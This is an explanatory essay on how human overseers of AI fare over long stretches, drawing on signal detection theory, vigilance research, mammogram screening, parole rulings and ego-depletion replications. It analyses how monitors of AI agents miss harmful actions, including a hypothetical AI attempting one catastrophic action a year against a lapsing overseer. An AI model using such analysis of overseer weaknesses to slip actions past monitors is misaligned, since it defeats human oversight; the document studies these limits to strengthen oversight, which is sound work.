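# Does human judgment stay reliable over very long stretches of oversight work?

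## Why does it matter how long a human overseer can last?

AI oversight means checking what an AI system does, judging whether it is acceptable, and stepping in when it is not. The overseer may be a person reading a chatbot's answers, an engineer approving the steps of an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks mostly on its own using software tools), or another AI system. Developers and governments rely on oversight because AI systems make mistakes that nobody foresaw. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

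Human oversight is only as good as the overseer's judgment, which has to stay good for as long as the work lasts. For most overseers today, that is a shift, or at most a career. But some proposals for keeping very capable AI safe rely on a person, or a mind copied from a person, to keep watching or thinking for centuries of experienced time, far longer than anyone has tested a human mind.

### Monitoring and deliberating

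*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight also includes judgments about justice and fairness, which is a rather different job from monitoring the system.

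Monitoring means catching rare bad actions in a long stream of acceptable ones, while deliberating means working out what is good or acceptable. Suppose an agent manages a hospital's records. An overseer is monitoring when they notice that one of the agent's ten thousand actions today will wipe a patient's file, and deliberating when they decide whether the agent may share records with researchers without asking the patients. Other people can check whether the file is gone, but there may be no way to check the decision about sharing except by deliberating more.

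Monitoring can run very long because an agent that works day and night may do harm at any point, and no test can list in advance every sequence of actions it could take (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). Deliberation runs long by design in some proposals. Indirect normativity, for example, defines an AI's goal as whatever some specified process of human reflection would conclude, so the reflection has to continue until its conclusions settle. Christiano (2012) gave a precise version of this idea in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, but did not think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

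Human oversight is already strained over periods far shorter than centuries. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who must follow an agent's intermediate steps faster than they can meaningfully review them, and who start approving its requests without looking. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long passive monitoring. Developers have responded partly by giving the monitoring to AI, but a person or another system still has to judge the AI overseers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, and their staff may struggle to verify the resulting arrangement.

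### Subjective time

If engineers could build a whole-brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular human brain that thinks as the original would, they could in principle run it on faster hardware so that it thinks faster than the original. Its subjective time, the time it experiences, would equal calendar time multiplied by the speed-up. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a forecast of an economy run by emulations, takes 1,000 times human speed as typical. At that speed, an emulation would live through a forty-year career in about fifteen days and 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year.

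Mars-500, the longest well-known simulation of a flight to Mars, lasted 520 days. Discussions of idealised human judgment sometimes involve a hypothetical person who thinks for 10,000 years, about 7,000 times as long.

The factor of 1,000 is an assumption about a hypothetical technology. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a more sceptical memo from 2026, estimates that emulations would run at up to about five times real time. At that top speed, 1,000 subjective years would take about two centuries. Everyone else would wait longer, but the emulated mind would still have to get through the same 1,000 years.

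Predicting the result of long deliberation, instead of having someone carry it out, doesn't help much either. An AI system might predict what a person would conclude after 1,000 years of thought, but if that person would have gone wrong in year 300, an accurate prediction would reproduce the mistake. HCH ("humans consulting HCH") is an attempt to get the results of long thought without a long-lived thinker. It is an imagined tree of people who each think briefly and pass subquestions to copies of the same process.

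### Measuring a monitor

If an overseer catches fewer harmful actions this month than last, psychologists would analyse the change with signal detection theory. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task.

The overseer forms an impression of how suspicious each action looks. Harmful actions look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap considerably, since some harmless actions look odd and some harmful ones look routine. In the simplest version of the theory, the impressions from harmless actions form one bell curve and those from harmful actions form another of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. When d′ is 0, the overseer cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019)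 uses the same definition of sensitivity for people working with automated aids.

The criterion is how much evidence the overseer demands before raising an alarm. It works like a line drawn across the scale of suspicion: the overseer flags everything above the line and lets everything below it pass. A flagged harmful action is a hit and a flagged harmless one is a false alarm. If c is the height of the line above the midpoint between the two curves, then

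- hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- false-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

An overseer with d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion (c = 0) has a hit rate of Φ(1), or 84%, and a false-alarm rate of Φ(−1), or 16%. If the criterion rises by 0.5 and d′ stays the same, hits fall to 69% and false alarms to 7%. If d′ instead falls to 1 and the criterion stays at 0, hits also fall to 69%, but false alarms rise to 31%. The table applies these rates to 10,000 actions, 100 of them harmful.

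| Overseer | d′ | Criterion | Hits | False alarms | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 84 | about 1,570 |
| Demands more evidence | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 69 | about 660 |
| Sees the difference less well | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69 | about 3,050 |

A manager who counted only the catches would see the same loss in both cases, but the two overseers need different remedies. An overseer whose criterion has risen can still tell harmful actions from harmless ones, so an instruction to flag on weaker evidence restores the 84% hit rate. Given the same instruction, the overseer whose d′ has fallen to 1 would reach 84% only by flagging half of all harmless actions. That overseer needs rest, better information or a replacement. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that audit recommendations,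 likewise argues that a single accuracy score cannot show whether a judge has become better at telling the difference or only more suspicious.

The neutral criterion is not necessarily the right one, either. The best criterion depends on how rare harm is and how bad each kind of error is, so even plain monitoring involves a value judgment. If one action in a hundred is harmful, the neutral criterion is best only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. An overseer who considered the two errors equally bad would do best with a criterion so strict that it caught about one harmful action in ten.

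Hits can also fall because the overseer is not looking. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of research on watching tasks, stresses that people may look away, doze or daydream, and report nothing while they do, so hits and false alarms drop together. It warns that these lapses can be mistaken for changes in sensitivity and criterion. In the example, an overseer whose mind is elsewhere for 18% of the actions would also score 69% hits, with 13% false alarms. Putting those rates into the formulas gives a d′ of about 1.6 and a criterion of about 0.3, which would wrongly suggest that the overseer had become both less sensitive and more reluctant to report.

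### Four ways for judgment to fail

Inattention of that sort is a momentary lapse. An overseer who misses a request to delete a file would have judged it correctly a minute earlier or later. A lapse can be disastrous if it comes at the wrong moment, but it doesn't change the overseer's standards.

A randomly inconsistent overseer is still paying attention, but approves a request on Monday and refuses an identical one on Thursday, with no trend in either direction. In the model, the criterion varies randomly from case to case. If this variation has a standard deviation of s, the measured d′ falls from 2 to 2/√(1 + s²). An s of about 1.7 therefore produces 69% hits and 31% false alarms, the same rates as a real loss of sensitivity. Averaging several judgments of the same request helps a good deal, because independent errors in opposite directions cancel.

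Judgment drift is a gradual change in the standard that a judge applies to the same kind of case. Averaging one judge's verdicts does not remove it, because the errors all lean the same way. Length of service matters most for this kind of error, since drift too slow to detect within a working life can still make an overseer unreliable over a thousand years. Suppose the criterion in the example rises by 0.001 a year. Over a forty-year career, the share of harmful actions the overseer catches falls from 84% to 83%. To detect that change reliably in one person, an examiner would need to plant more than 20,000 harmful actions at each end of the career. After 1,000 years the criterion has risen by 1 and the overseer catches half of the harmful actions. After 10,000 years the overseer catches practically none. Real drift might not be this steady, and it could level off or reverse.

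Value drift is a deeper change, in what a mind ultimately cares about rather than what it believes. An overseer who stops worrying about deleted files after learning that the hospital keeps backups has changed a belief. If they no longer mind what happens to the patients, their values have changed, and they may still notice every leaked record without regarding any of them as a harm. Signal detection theory is little help in detecting this, because someone has to decide which actions count as harmful before anyone can compute a hit rate. The overseer could keep a d′ of 2 indefinitely if scored against their own new labels.

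### Why a drifting judge may not notice

Overseers usually find out about false alarms, because someone investigates the flagged action and reports that it was fine, but misses tend to go unnoticed. In the table, the overseer at the start raises about 1,650 alarms, of which 84, or 5%, are correct. After the criterion has risen, the overseer raises about 730 alarms, of which 69, or 9%, are correct. The overseer's work appears to have improved in the only record they are likely to see, even though the number of missed harmful actions has nearly doubled, from 16 to 31.

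*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) offers some experimental support for the idea that a person's threshold can move unnoticed. It compares two designs of AI decision aid and reports that the design can change how much evidence people require without the usual performance measures showing it. Subject experts were affected too. The shift came from the aid's design rather than years of service, so the result bears only indirectly on slow drift. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of a similar problem in whole oversight systems, which may be failing from overload long before any particular harm gets past them.

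Deliberation makes the problem worse, because the judge has to use their present standard to examine the past one. A judge who rereads their own verdict from two centuries ago and agrees with it will see no cause for alarm. If they disagree, they will probably think they have outgrown a mistake, since becoming corrupted can feel much like learning something.

A check therefore needs something that has not changed along with the judge, such as a file of old cases with the original verdicts, other people with a different history, or an earlier saved copy of the same mind. These can reveal that the judgment has changed, but they cannot show by themselves which judgment was better. Not every change is a fault, since a person who sets out to deliberate for a thousand years hopes to change their mind about something.

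## How quickly does attention fade while watching for rare events?

In laboratory tests, people who watch for rare events usually start missing more of them within half an hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and most of it happens within minutes. It is the best-studied way that monitoring gets worse with time.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews on patrol over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that revealed German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on tank crews, these operators were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why.

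Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task and published the results in 1948. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) describes how watchers sat in monotonous surroundings for two hours, looking at a thin line that moved like a clock hand around a plain white background. The line normally jumped one step at a time, but occasionally it jumped two, and the watcher had to report it. Anyone who glanced away at that moment missed the signal. Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes, then more gradually until the end.

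According to *The vigilance decrement*, a half-hour break or a telephone call during the watch reduced or removed the decline in performance, and so did telling watchers how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

Much shorter pauses can help too. In a 1958 experiment, Jenkins asked people to watch a clock-like dial for double steps while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer double steps and responded to the light more slowly as time went on. A 30-second pause every five minutes made both effects much smaller. In the same year, McCormack found that a longer interruption after 40 minutes of watching restored more of the lost response speed than a shorter one.

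Other early laboratories found declines of a similar shape from different starting points. The review reproduces three of their curves, all from tasks with about 30 signals an hour in which watchers knew where on the display to look. In the first, detection fell from about 85% of signals to about 75%. In the second, it fell from about 67% to just over 50% in two hours, and in the third, from about 72% to just over 50% in 80 minutes. Watchers in the second and third were already missing around 30% of signals before they had time to tire.

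*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that, across many tasks, the decline in performance is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. The decline can be much faster. In a test that Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) recommend in *Beyond detection rate*, people watch a stream of images and report any that stays on screen for 1.12 seconds instead of the usual 0.8, and detection drops within three minutes. When Jerison gave people three displays to watch at once, their performance fell from the first signal. But Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch and saw little or no decline over several hours, although the watchers missed many signals throughout.

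So how fast attention fades in the first half-hour is a poor guide to the rest of the day. If it kept fading at that rate, a watcher would be nearly useless by the end of a shift, and none of these curves suggests that.

### What changes during a watch?

A watcher may detect fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from noise (lower sensitivity), because they need more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion), or because there are periods when they aren't looking. Psychologists have argued about the relative importance of these causes since 1963, when two pairs of researchers published opposite answers.

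Broadbent and Gregory tested people with sounds and lights and concluded that the criterion became stricter during a watch. But their watchers did not detect fewer signals as time went on, so the experiment did not produce the decline it was supposed to explain. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock whose hand moved smoothly but occasionally paused for a moment, and found that d′ fell. It fell even in a forced-choice version, where reluctance to report signals makes no difference because people have to pick an answer every time.

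Pace was one obvious possible explanation. Mackworth and Taylor's watchers responded about every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less. Researchers call the number of events per minute, including both signals and non-signals, the event rate. In 1965 Broadbent and Gregory tried again with a flash every 3.5 seconds, and sensitivity still did not fall. That year Jane Mackworth found that sensitivity fell when the background flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly.

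Parasuraman and Davies proposed in 1977 that sensitivity falls when events come fast and the watcher has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. This rule accounted for most of the conflicting results. Parasuraman tested it in 1979 with sounds played 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listeners had to detect a tone within a burst of noise, which they could do from that burst alone. Others had to detect when a tone was slightly louder than usual, which required remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, which is consistent with listeners becoming stricter about what they reported. Only the listeners comparing loudness at the faster pace also lost sensitivity.

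A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues made the loss look much more general. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. But many of those studies may have had a measurement problem described by Skinner and Giesbrecht. Watchers in these experiments raise very few false alarms, so the false-alarm rate starts near zero and can hardly fall any further.

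Suppose a watcher with a d′ of 4 starts with 84% hits and 0.1% false alarms, which means less than one expected false alarm over 300 harmless events. The criterion then rises by 0.5, so hits fall to 69% and false alarms to 0.02%. The experimenter will probably count no false alarms in either period and see only the drop in hits. The usual calculation then gives a d′ that is 0.5 lower, even though the watcher can tell signals from non-signals just as well as before.

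Thomson and colleagues tried to get round this problem in 2016. They showed people a series of words and asked them to respond to four-legged animals. For one group they mixed in the names of other animals as lures, which produced enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers analysed only the responses to targets and lures, they found that the criterion had risen but sensitivity had not fallen. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts of this kind, but considers it unwarranted to reject them all.

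More recent work adds lapses to the calculation. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, asked people to imagine that they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared. Numbers that averaged above 500 suggested malicious activity and numbers below 500 suggested normal activity, with a good deal of overlap. One display in five was malicious, and the task lasted 12 minutes. In the researchers' model, the chance that a watcher reports an attack is

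(1 − ℓ) × Φ((R − k)/τ) + ℓ × g

where R is the average of the four numbers, k is the watcher's cutoff, and τ is the amount of random error in their mental estimate of the average. With probability ℓ the watcher has lapsed and is only guessing, and g is the chance that the guess is "attack".

Among the 180 people in the analysis, the hit rate fell by about one percentage point between the first four minutes and the last four, too little to distinguish from no change. Lapses rose from 5% to 7% of displays, and people guessed "attack" less often during them. But people's estimates became more accurate, so they were improving at the task when they paid attention. Their cutoff for answering "attack" did not change. This was a mild test, since 12 minutes is short and real harm is usually much rarer than one event in five. Still, judging what numbers mean is closer to reviewing an AI agent's actions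 than watching a clock hand is.

In these studies, the evidence that people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal and lapse more often is stronger than the evidence that they become less sensitive to signals. The loss of sensitivity seems to depend on the task.

Watchers may adopt the stricter criterion partly because they learn how rare signals are. Craig argued in 1978, after analysing 30 published studies, that watchers expect too many signals at first and then adjust until they report about as many as actually occur. If he is right, this learning accounts for some of the vigilance decrement. The decrement is still a problem for anyone who depends on the watcher, because matching the number of reports to the number of signals takes no account of how bad a miss would be.

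### Why does attention fade?

One family of theories treats attention as a limited supply that watching drains. This fits the results in which more work made performance worse, such as those from Jerison's three displays and the faster event rates. But Sharpe and Tyndall argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025) that performance falls too soon, and recovers too quickly after a brief break, for depletion to be the whole explanation. The recovery after Mackworth's telephone call is also hard for the theory to explain, since answering a call is not obviously a rest.

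Another explanation, the mindlessness theory, is that watching is so dull and repetitive that people start responding automatically and their minds drift off. Adams's complicated tasks support this, since performance on them did not decline. So does a 1984 experiment in which Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. Detection fell over time when the signal was any pair that differed by no more than one, but rose when the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14. However, Loeb and colleagues could not reproduce that improvement in 1987. Fisk and Schneider had already reported nearly the opposite of what the theory predicts. They trained people over several hundred trials until part of the task became automatic, and found that performance on that part stayed steady while performance on the effortful part declined.

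People report that their minds wander more as a task goes on. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025), 310 students pressed a key for every digit except 3 and rated their attention 15 times in ten minutes, from 1 (completely on the task) to 5 (completely off it). The average rating rose from about 1.4 to 1.8, and an index of accuracy fell by about 7%. Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of −0.48 between the two trends.

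That correlation doesn't show which change caused the other. Students who said they were motivated or interested had a smaller rise in mind wandering, and their response times stayed more even, but their accuracy fell about as much as everyone else's. If mind wandering were the main cause of the errors, their accuracy should have fallen less.

According to opportunity-cost theory, which Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013, the mind keeps comparing the current task with other things it could be doing, and watching an empty screen soon seems less worthwhile than the alternatives. Thomson and colleagues proposed a related theory, in which people have as much attention at the end of a watch as at the beginning but less control over where it goes. Both theories predict more mind wandering over time, so the student study can't show which is right. Either could explain why urging people to try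 harder failed in Mackworth's experiment, since it changes neither the task nor its rewards.

A clearer test would be to raise the stakes suddenly, late in a watch. Performance should recover only partly if the supply of attention has run low, but fully and immediately if attention has merely shifted elsewhere. For now, *The vigilance decrement* agrees with Broadbent's old view that no single theory will explain all the findings and that several of these causes often operate together.

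### Is perfect vigilance impossible?

Sharpe and Tyndall go further than any of these theories. They argue that perfect vigilance, meaning absolute and uninterrupted awareness of the environment, is impossible for humans.

Sharpe and Tyndall draw on several kinds of evidence. Attention seems to work in pulses, with processing growing stronger and weaker several times a second. Brain networks that are active during mind wandering alternate with those that handle outside tasks. The chemical systems that support attention also fluctuate, and people may lose hold of their goals unless they refresh them from time to time. Sharpe and Tyndall also consider the obvious counterexamples, including elite soldiers, experienced meditators and people on the stimulant modafinil, all of whom can hold their attention unusually well. They reply that these people manage the limits of attention better but don't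 escape them, since even elite performers show lapses when researchers look closely.

The conclusion is probably true, but it only rules out perfect attention. By itself, it doesn't show that attention declines, because it would also hold for a watcher who lapsed 5% of the time in the first minute and 5% of the time ten years later.

A dip in attention that lasts a fraction of a second can hide an equally brief blip, but not an image that stays on the screen until the watcher has finished with it. The claim is also hard to test because of how counterexamples are handled. If any fluctuation counts as proof of the limit, and any long success counts as good management of it, it is difficult to say what would count as an exception.

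Attention does not fade quickly in every species. Ridgway and colleagues reported in 2009 that dolphins could keep detecting target tones continuously for at least 120 hours. The researchers thought the likely reason was that dolphins sleep with one half of the brain at a time. Jumping spiders, however, get worse within about 12 minutes, much as people do.

Even so, where a single miss is unacceptable, a steady rate of lapses is enough to make a very long watch fail. Suppose an AI system attempts one catastrophic action a year, and the overseer misses it only if their attention has lapsed, which happens a constant 7% of the time. Gyles and colleagues estimated this rate for the end of their task. The overseer's first miss would come after about 14 years on average. Their chance of catching every action would be about 5% over a forty-year career and practically nil over 1,000 years.

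Sharpe and Tyndall advise giving continuous watching to machines and saving people for work that needs context or moral judgment. In the terms used earlier, people would hand over much of the monitoring and keep the deliberation.

### Reading mammograms

Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratories, where a missed signal harms nobody. Breast screening is one of the few real watching jobs researchers have studied on a large scale. In England, two experts examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches, and decide whether to recall her for more tests. Fewer than one woman in a hundred turns out to have cancer.

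Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether reversing the second expert's reading order could counter fading attention. Two experts who work through a batch in the same order should both be at their worst for the same women, whereas if the second starts from the other end, at least one should be fairly fresh for each woman near the ends of the batch. Software at 46 screening centres randomly assigned batches to the same or reversed order, in a trial covering 1,194,147 women.

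Reversing the order made almost no difference. The experts found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read the cases in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read them in the same order, and the rates of recall and disagreement barely differed. Reversing the order may not have helped because detection hardly declined over a batch. When the researchers looked at individual experts afterwards, the odds of detecting a cancer were nearly the same for the fortieth case as for the first, although the share of women recalled had fallen from 6.4% to 4.6%.

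The batches were short, though. Half covered 35 women or fewer, and 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes. In most centres the second expert could also see the first expert's decision, but the result was the same in the 16 centres that prevented this.

Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, used the trial's data to study longer stretches of work. They joined batches that an expert had read without a pause of 20 minutes or more, and followed 360 experts through up to 200 women in a row, which took most experts more than two hours. They also counted cancers found within three years of the screening, so they could estimate how many the experts had missed.

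| Women examined since the last break | Share recalled for more tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The experts worked faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they caught. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the difference between the highest and lowest recall rates would amount to about 28,400 unnecessary recalls. To check whether easier cases came later, the researchers looked at batches that the two experts had read in opposite orders, and found the same pattern in both orders. The pattern also held when they compared sessions of the same length, so it did not come from faster experts choosing to work longer.

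"No significant change" does not rule out a small one. The study's best estimate was that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% with every five additional women. Compounded over 200 women, that is a fall of about 8%, with a margin of error from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 3%. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists reported a small but significant loss, with 5% fewer cancers detected over the first 100 cases. The English estimate for the same number of cases is a fall of about 4%, so the two studies may agree more than their conclusions suggest, although the English figure is also compatible with no loss. In Norway, as in England, false alarms fell much more than detections, by 19%.

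Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think experts in both countries became stricter during a session. That is also the most consistent laboratory finding, so the clinical and laboratory results agree more than they first appear to. They suggest that English experts start a session recalling women on very slight evidence, so when they become stricter, most of the recalls they drop are of women without cancer. Experts who were already strict at the start would miss more cancers with the same shift.

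### Why the clinic and the laboratory differ

A mammogram stays on the screen until the expert has decided, whereas Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment. An expert whose mind wanders for ten seconds can look again. Experts also choose their own pace and, within limits, their own breaks. The images vary more than the movement of a clock hand, and the experts have strong reasons to care about the result.

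They also get plenty of practice, since English rules require each to read at least 5,000 cases a year. They take an annual test and audit their results against their peers', and their centres review the cancers they missed. This feedback comes much later than the feedback Mackworth gave, but his watchers usually got none.

We can't tell from the data which of these differences matters most, because they all occur together. Evidence from airports suggests that pace matters. One study compared baggage screeners who worked for 20 minutes with others who could stop whenever they liked, up to an hour. Both groups caught about the same share of simulated threats, but performance declined with time when the bags came quickly.

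Expertise alone seems to offer less protection. Sharpe and Tyndall cite studies in which, within ten minutes, highly trained lifeguards became significantly worse at spotting drowning swimmers, regardless of their experience.

For someone overseeing AI, then, the design of the job may matter more than the length of the shift. A reviewer working through a queue of actions that wait for approval is much like an expert reading mammograms. Someone who watches an agent act in real time is closer to a radar operator, and more so the faster the agent works.

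None of these studies followed people through an uninterrupted watch of more than a few hours, and the mammogram analysis stopped at 200 women. That analysis does offer one hint about longer periods, because the shift toward a stricter criterion during a session had largely reversed by the next day. The recall rate started again at about 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes, and at about 5% after at least eight hours away. A tendency that resets every night would not build up into a large error over a career, or even a thousand years. But the trial lasted only one year at each centre, which is too short to show whether experts' starting criterion slowly changes over the years.

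## Do tiredness and repeated decisions make judgment worse?

Overseers also have to decide what to do about what they notice, sometimes dozens of times a day, and they get tired. People often blame poor decisions late in the day on "decision fatigue", a term that tends to mix together three different claims. The first is that making many decisions makes the later ones worse. The second, which psychologists call ego depletion, is that self-control runs on a limited supply of mental energy, so forcing yourself to concentrate on one task leaves less for the next. The third is that losing sleep impairs thinking.

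One of these claims can be true when another is false. A judge might decide badly after thirty cases out of boredom, without having used up any mental resource, and another might have slept only four hours before hearing any cases. The evidence for the effects of lost sleep is much stronger than the evidence for the other two.

### The Israeli parole judges

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months. Most were on requests for parole, and the rest on requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. They stopped twice to eat, which divided the day into three sessions.

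At the start of a session, the judges granted about 65% of requests. By the end they granted almost none, and after the food break the rate returned to about 65%. The decline remained when the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, the time served, previous imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. All eight judges were more generous at the beginning of a session than at the end.

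Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then fell back on the easier option of leaving things as they were. Refusals did seem easier. They took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for approvals, and the written verdicts were about half as long. The number of cases a judge had already heard also predicted refusals better than the number of minutes elapsed. But the two rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate, and nobody measured how tired the judges were.

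Weinshall-Margel and Shapard soon objected that the order of cases was not random. They learned from people involved in the hearings, including a judge, that prisoners without lawyers usually went last in each session. These prisoners were also less likely to get parole, so approvals would decline during a session even if the judge never tired. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, pointed out that Danziger and colleagues did not report whether it was still as steep.

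Glöckner also showed how a perfectly consistent judge could produce much the same pattern. He simulated 10,000 randomly ordered cases, 36% of which deserved approval, and made approvals take longer on average, as they did in the real hearings. Sessions lasted up to an hour. If the next case would overrun, the judge took a break and heard that case first afterwards.

With five minutes left, only 12% of the approvals were short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the refusals. The share of approvals among the cases that fit was therefore

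(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

So refusals filled the end of each session, and the postponed approvals raised the approval rate at the start of the next. In the simulation, the rate began at about 45% and fell nearly to zero.

This explanation requires judges to roughly predict how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges knew nothing about a case until it began. When Glöckner removed that foresight from his simulation, the decline disappeared. He then made each ruling slightly resemble the one before and left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done in their graph, and a drop of about 15 percentage points returned. His account also does not easily explain why judges were so generous first thing in the morning. He estimated that this kind of planning could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points, and he did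 not rule out fatigue as a cause of the rest.

Two of the original researchers have since studied new data from the same parole system in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025). The study covers 804 rulings from 2005, 2006 and 2008, including the last cases of each session. Approvals fell from about 60% to about 30%. The decline did not depend on whether prisoners had lawyers, and the researchers found little sign that judges' planning was the main cause.

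A fall of that size is much less dramatic than a fall to zero, though I would not call it small. Its cause is still unknown, and hunger, bad mood and fatigue are all possible explanations. Meier and colleagues also mention a study of asylum judges that found the opposite pattern, with earlier applicants less likely to succeed.

The new study also gives a reason to think that the late refusals were often mistakes. Because a prisoner's place in the queue was largely arbitrary, Meier and colleagues could use it to estimate the effect of early release. They found that a rise of one percentage point in the chance of parole lowered the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 percentage points. If that is right, judges did not reduce returns to prison by being stricter at the end of a session.

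Writers on AI in law often cite the parole study's "hungry judge" effect to answer worries about biased software. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects to this use because the effect itself is doubtful.

### Is self-control a fuel?

Danziger and colleagues drew on the theory of ego depletion, which Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, describe the usual experiment. Some people start with a task that demands self-control, while others start with an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that demands self-control, and the theory predicts that people who started with the harder task will do worse on it.

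Psychologists usually report the result as d, the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. A 2010 meta-analysis of published experiments estimated d at 0.62. If that were accurate, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the other about 67% of the time. But small experiments are more likely to reach a journal if they find something striking. *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2016) acknowledges that another team's correction for this bias brought the estimate close to zero.

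Large groups of laboratories then ran new experiments, fixing their methods and analyses in advance. The first, published in 2016 as *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, involved 23 laboratories and 2,141 people. Its estimate of d was 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Supporters of the theory complained that the tasks in that test were unusual. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021) therefore asked experts in the field to propose typical ones. Each of 36 laboratories used one of two procedures. In one, people crossed out the letter "e" in a text under easy or difficult rules, and the researchers then measured how long they persisted at geometric puzzles that had no solution. In the other, people wrote a story with or without awkward restrictions and then answered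 questions that called for careful estimation.

| Evidence | Laboratories | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 test | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues, after planned exclusions | 36 | 2,463 | 0.06 |
| Vohs and colleagues, everyone | 36 | 3,531 | 0.08 |

The result across all participants was statistically significant, but a d of 0.08 means that a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen non-depleted person about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if depletion had no effect.

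Englert and Bertrams argue that even this test is inconclusive. Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, blames the 2016 result on a short computer task that left hardly anyone depleted. The 2021 data provide some support for this, since the effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue, although this finding was exploratory. *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, from 2024, reports that people made more aggressive choices after about 45 minutes of demanding tasks, and suggests that the usual experiments are too short. Baumeister also points to a 2025 test by Dang and colleagues, in which several dozen researchers on different continents found a clear effect that he considers medium or large.

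Baumeister also argues, less convincingly, that if the hundreds of positive findings were due to luck, there should be just as many showing that people perform better when depleted. That would be true only if researchers and journals were equally keen to publish both kinds of result.

Baumeister has also changed the theory. A good incentive can restore a depleted person's performance for a while, so he now thinks that people conserve their energy rather than use it up. Even on his account, then, the word "fuel" is a bit misleading. The large tests make it unlikely that a few minutes of self-control have much effect on later performance. Hours of it may have a larger effect, and the 2025 result is a good reason to keep the question open.

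### Nurses on an advice line

Overseers make decisions for hours at a time, so evidence from real jobs is more useful than evidence from short laboratory tasks. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses on Sweden's telephone medical advice line. On each call, the nurse rates how urgently the patient needs to be seen on a five-point scale. The researchers set their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data.

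The researchers expected tired nurses to fall back on the rating they usually gave for each type of complaint, and to rate calls as more urgent out of caution. To test this, they compared nurses taking calls from the same queue on the same afternoons. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for a little over half an hour and taken about four. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break.

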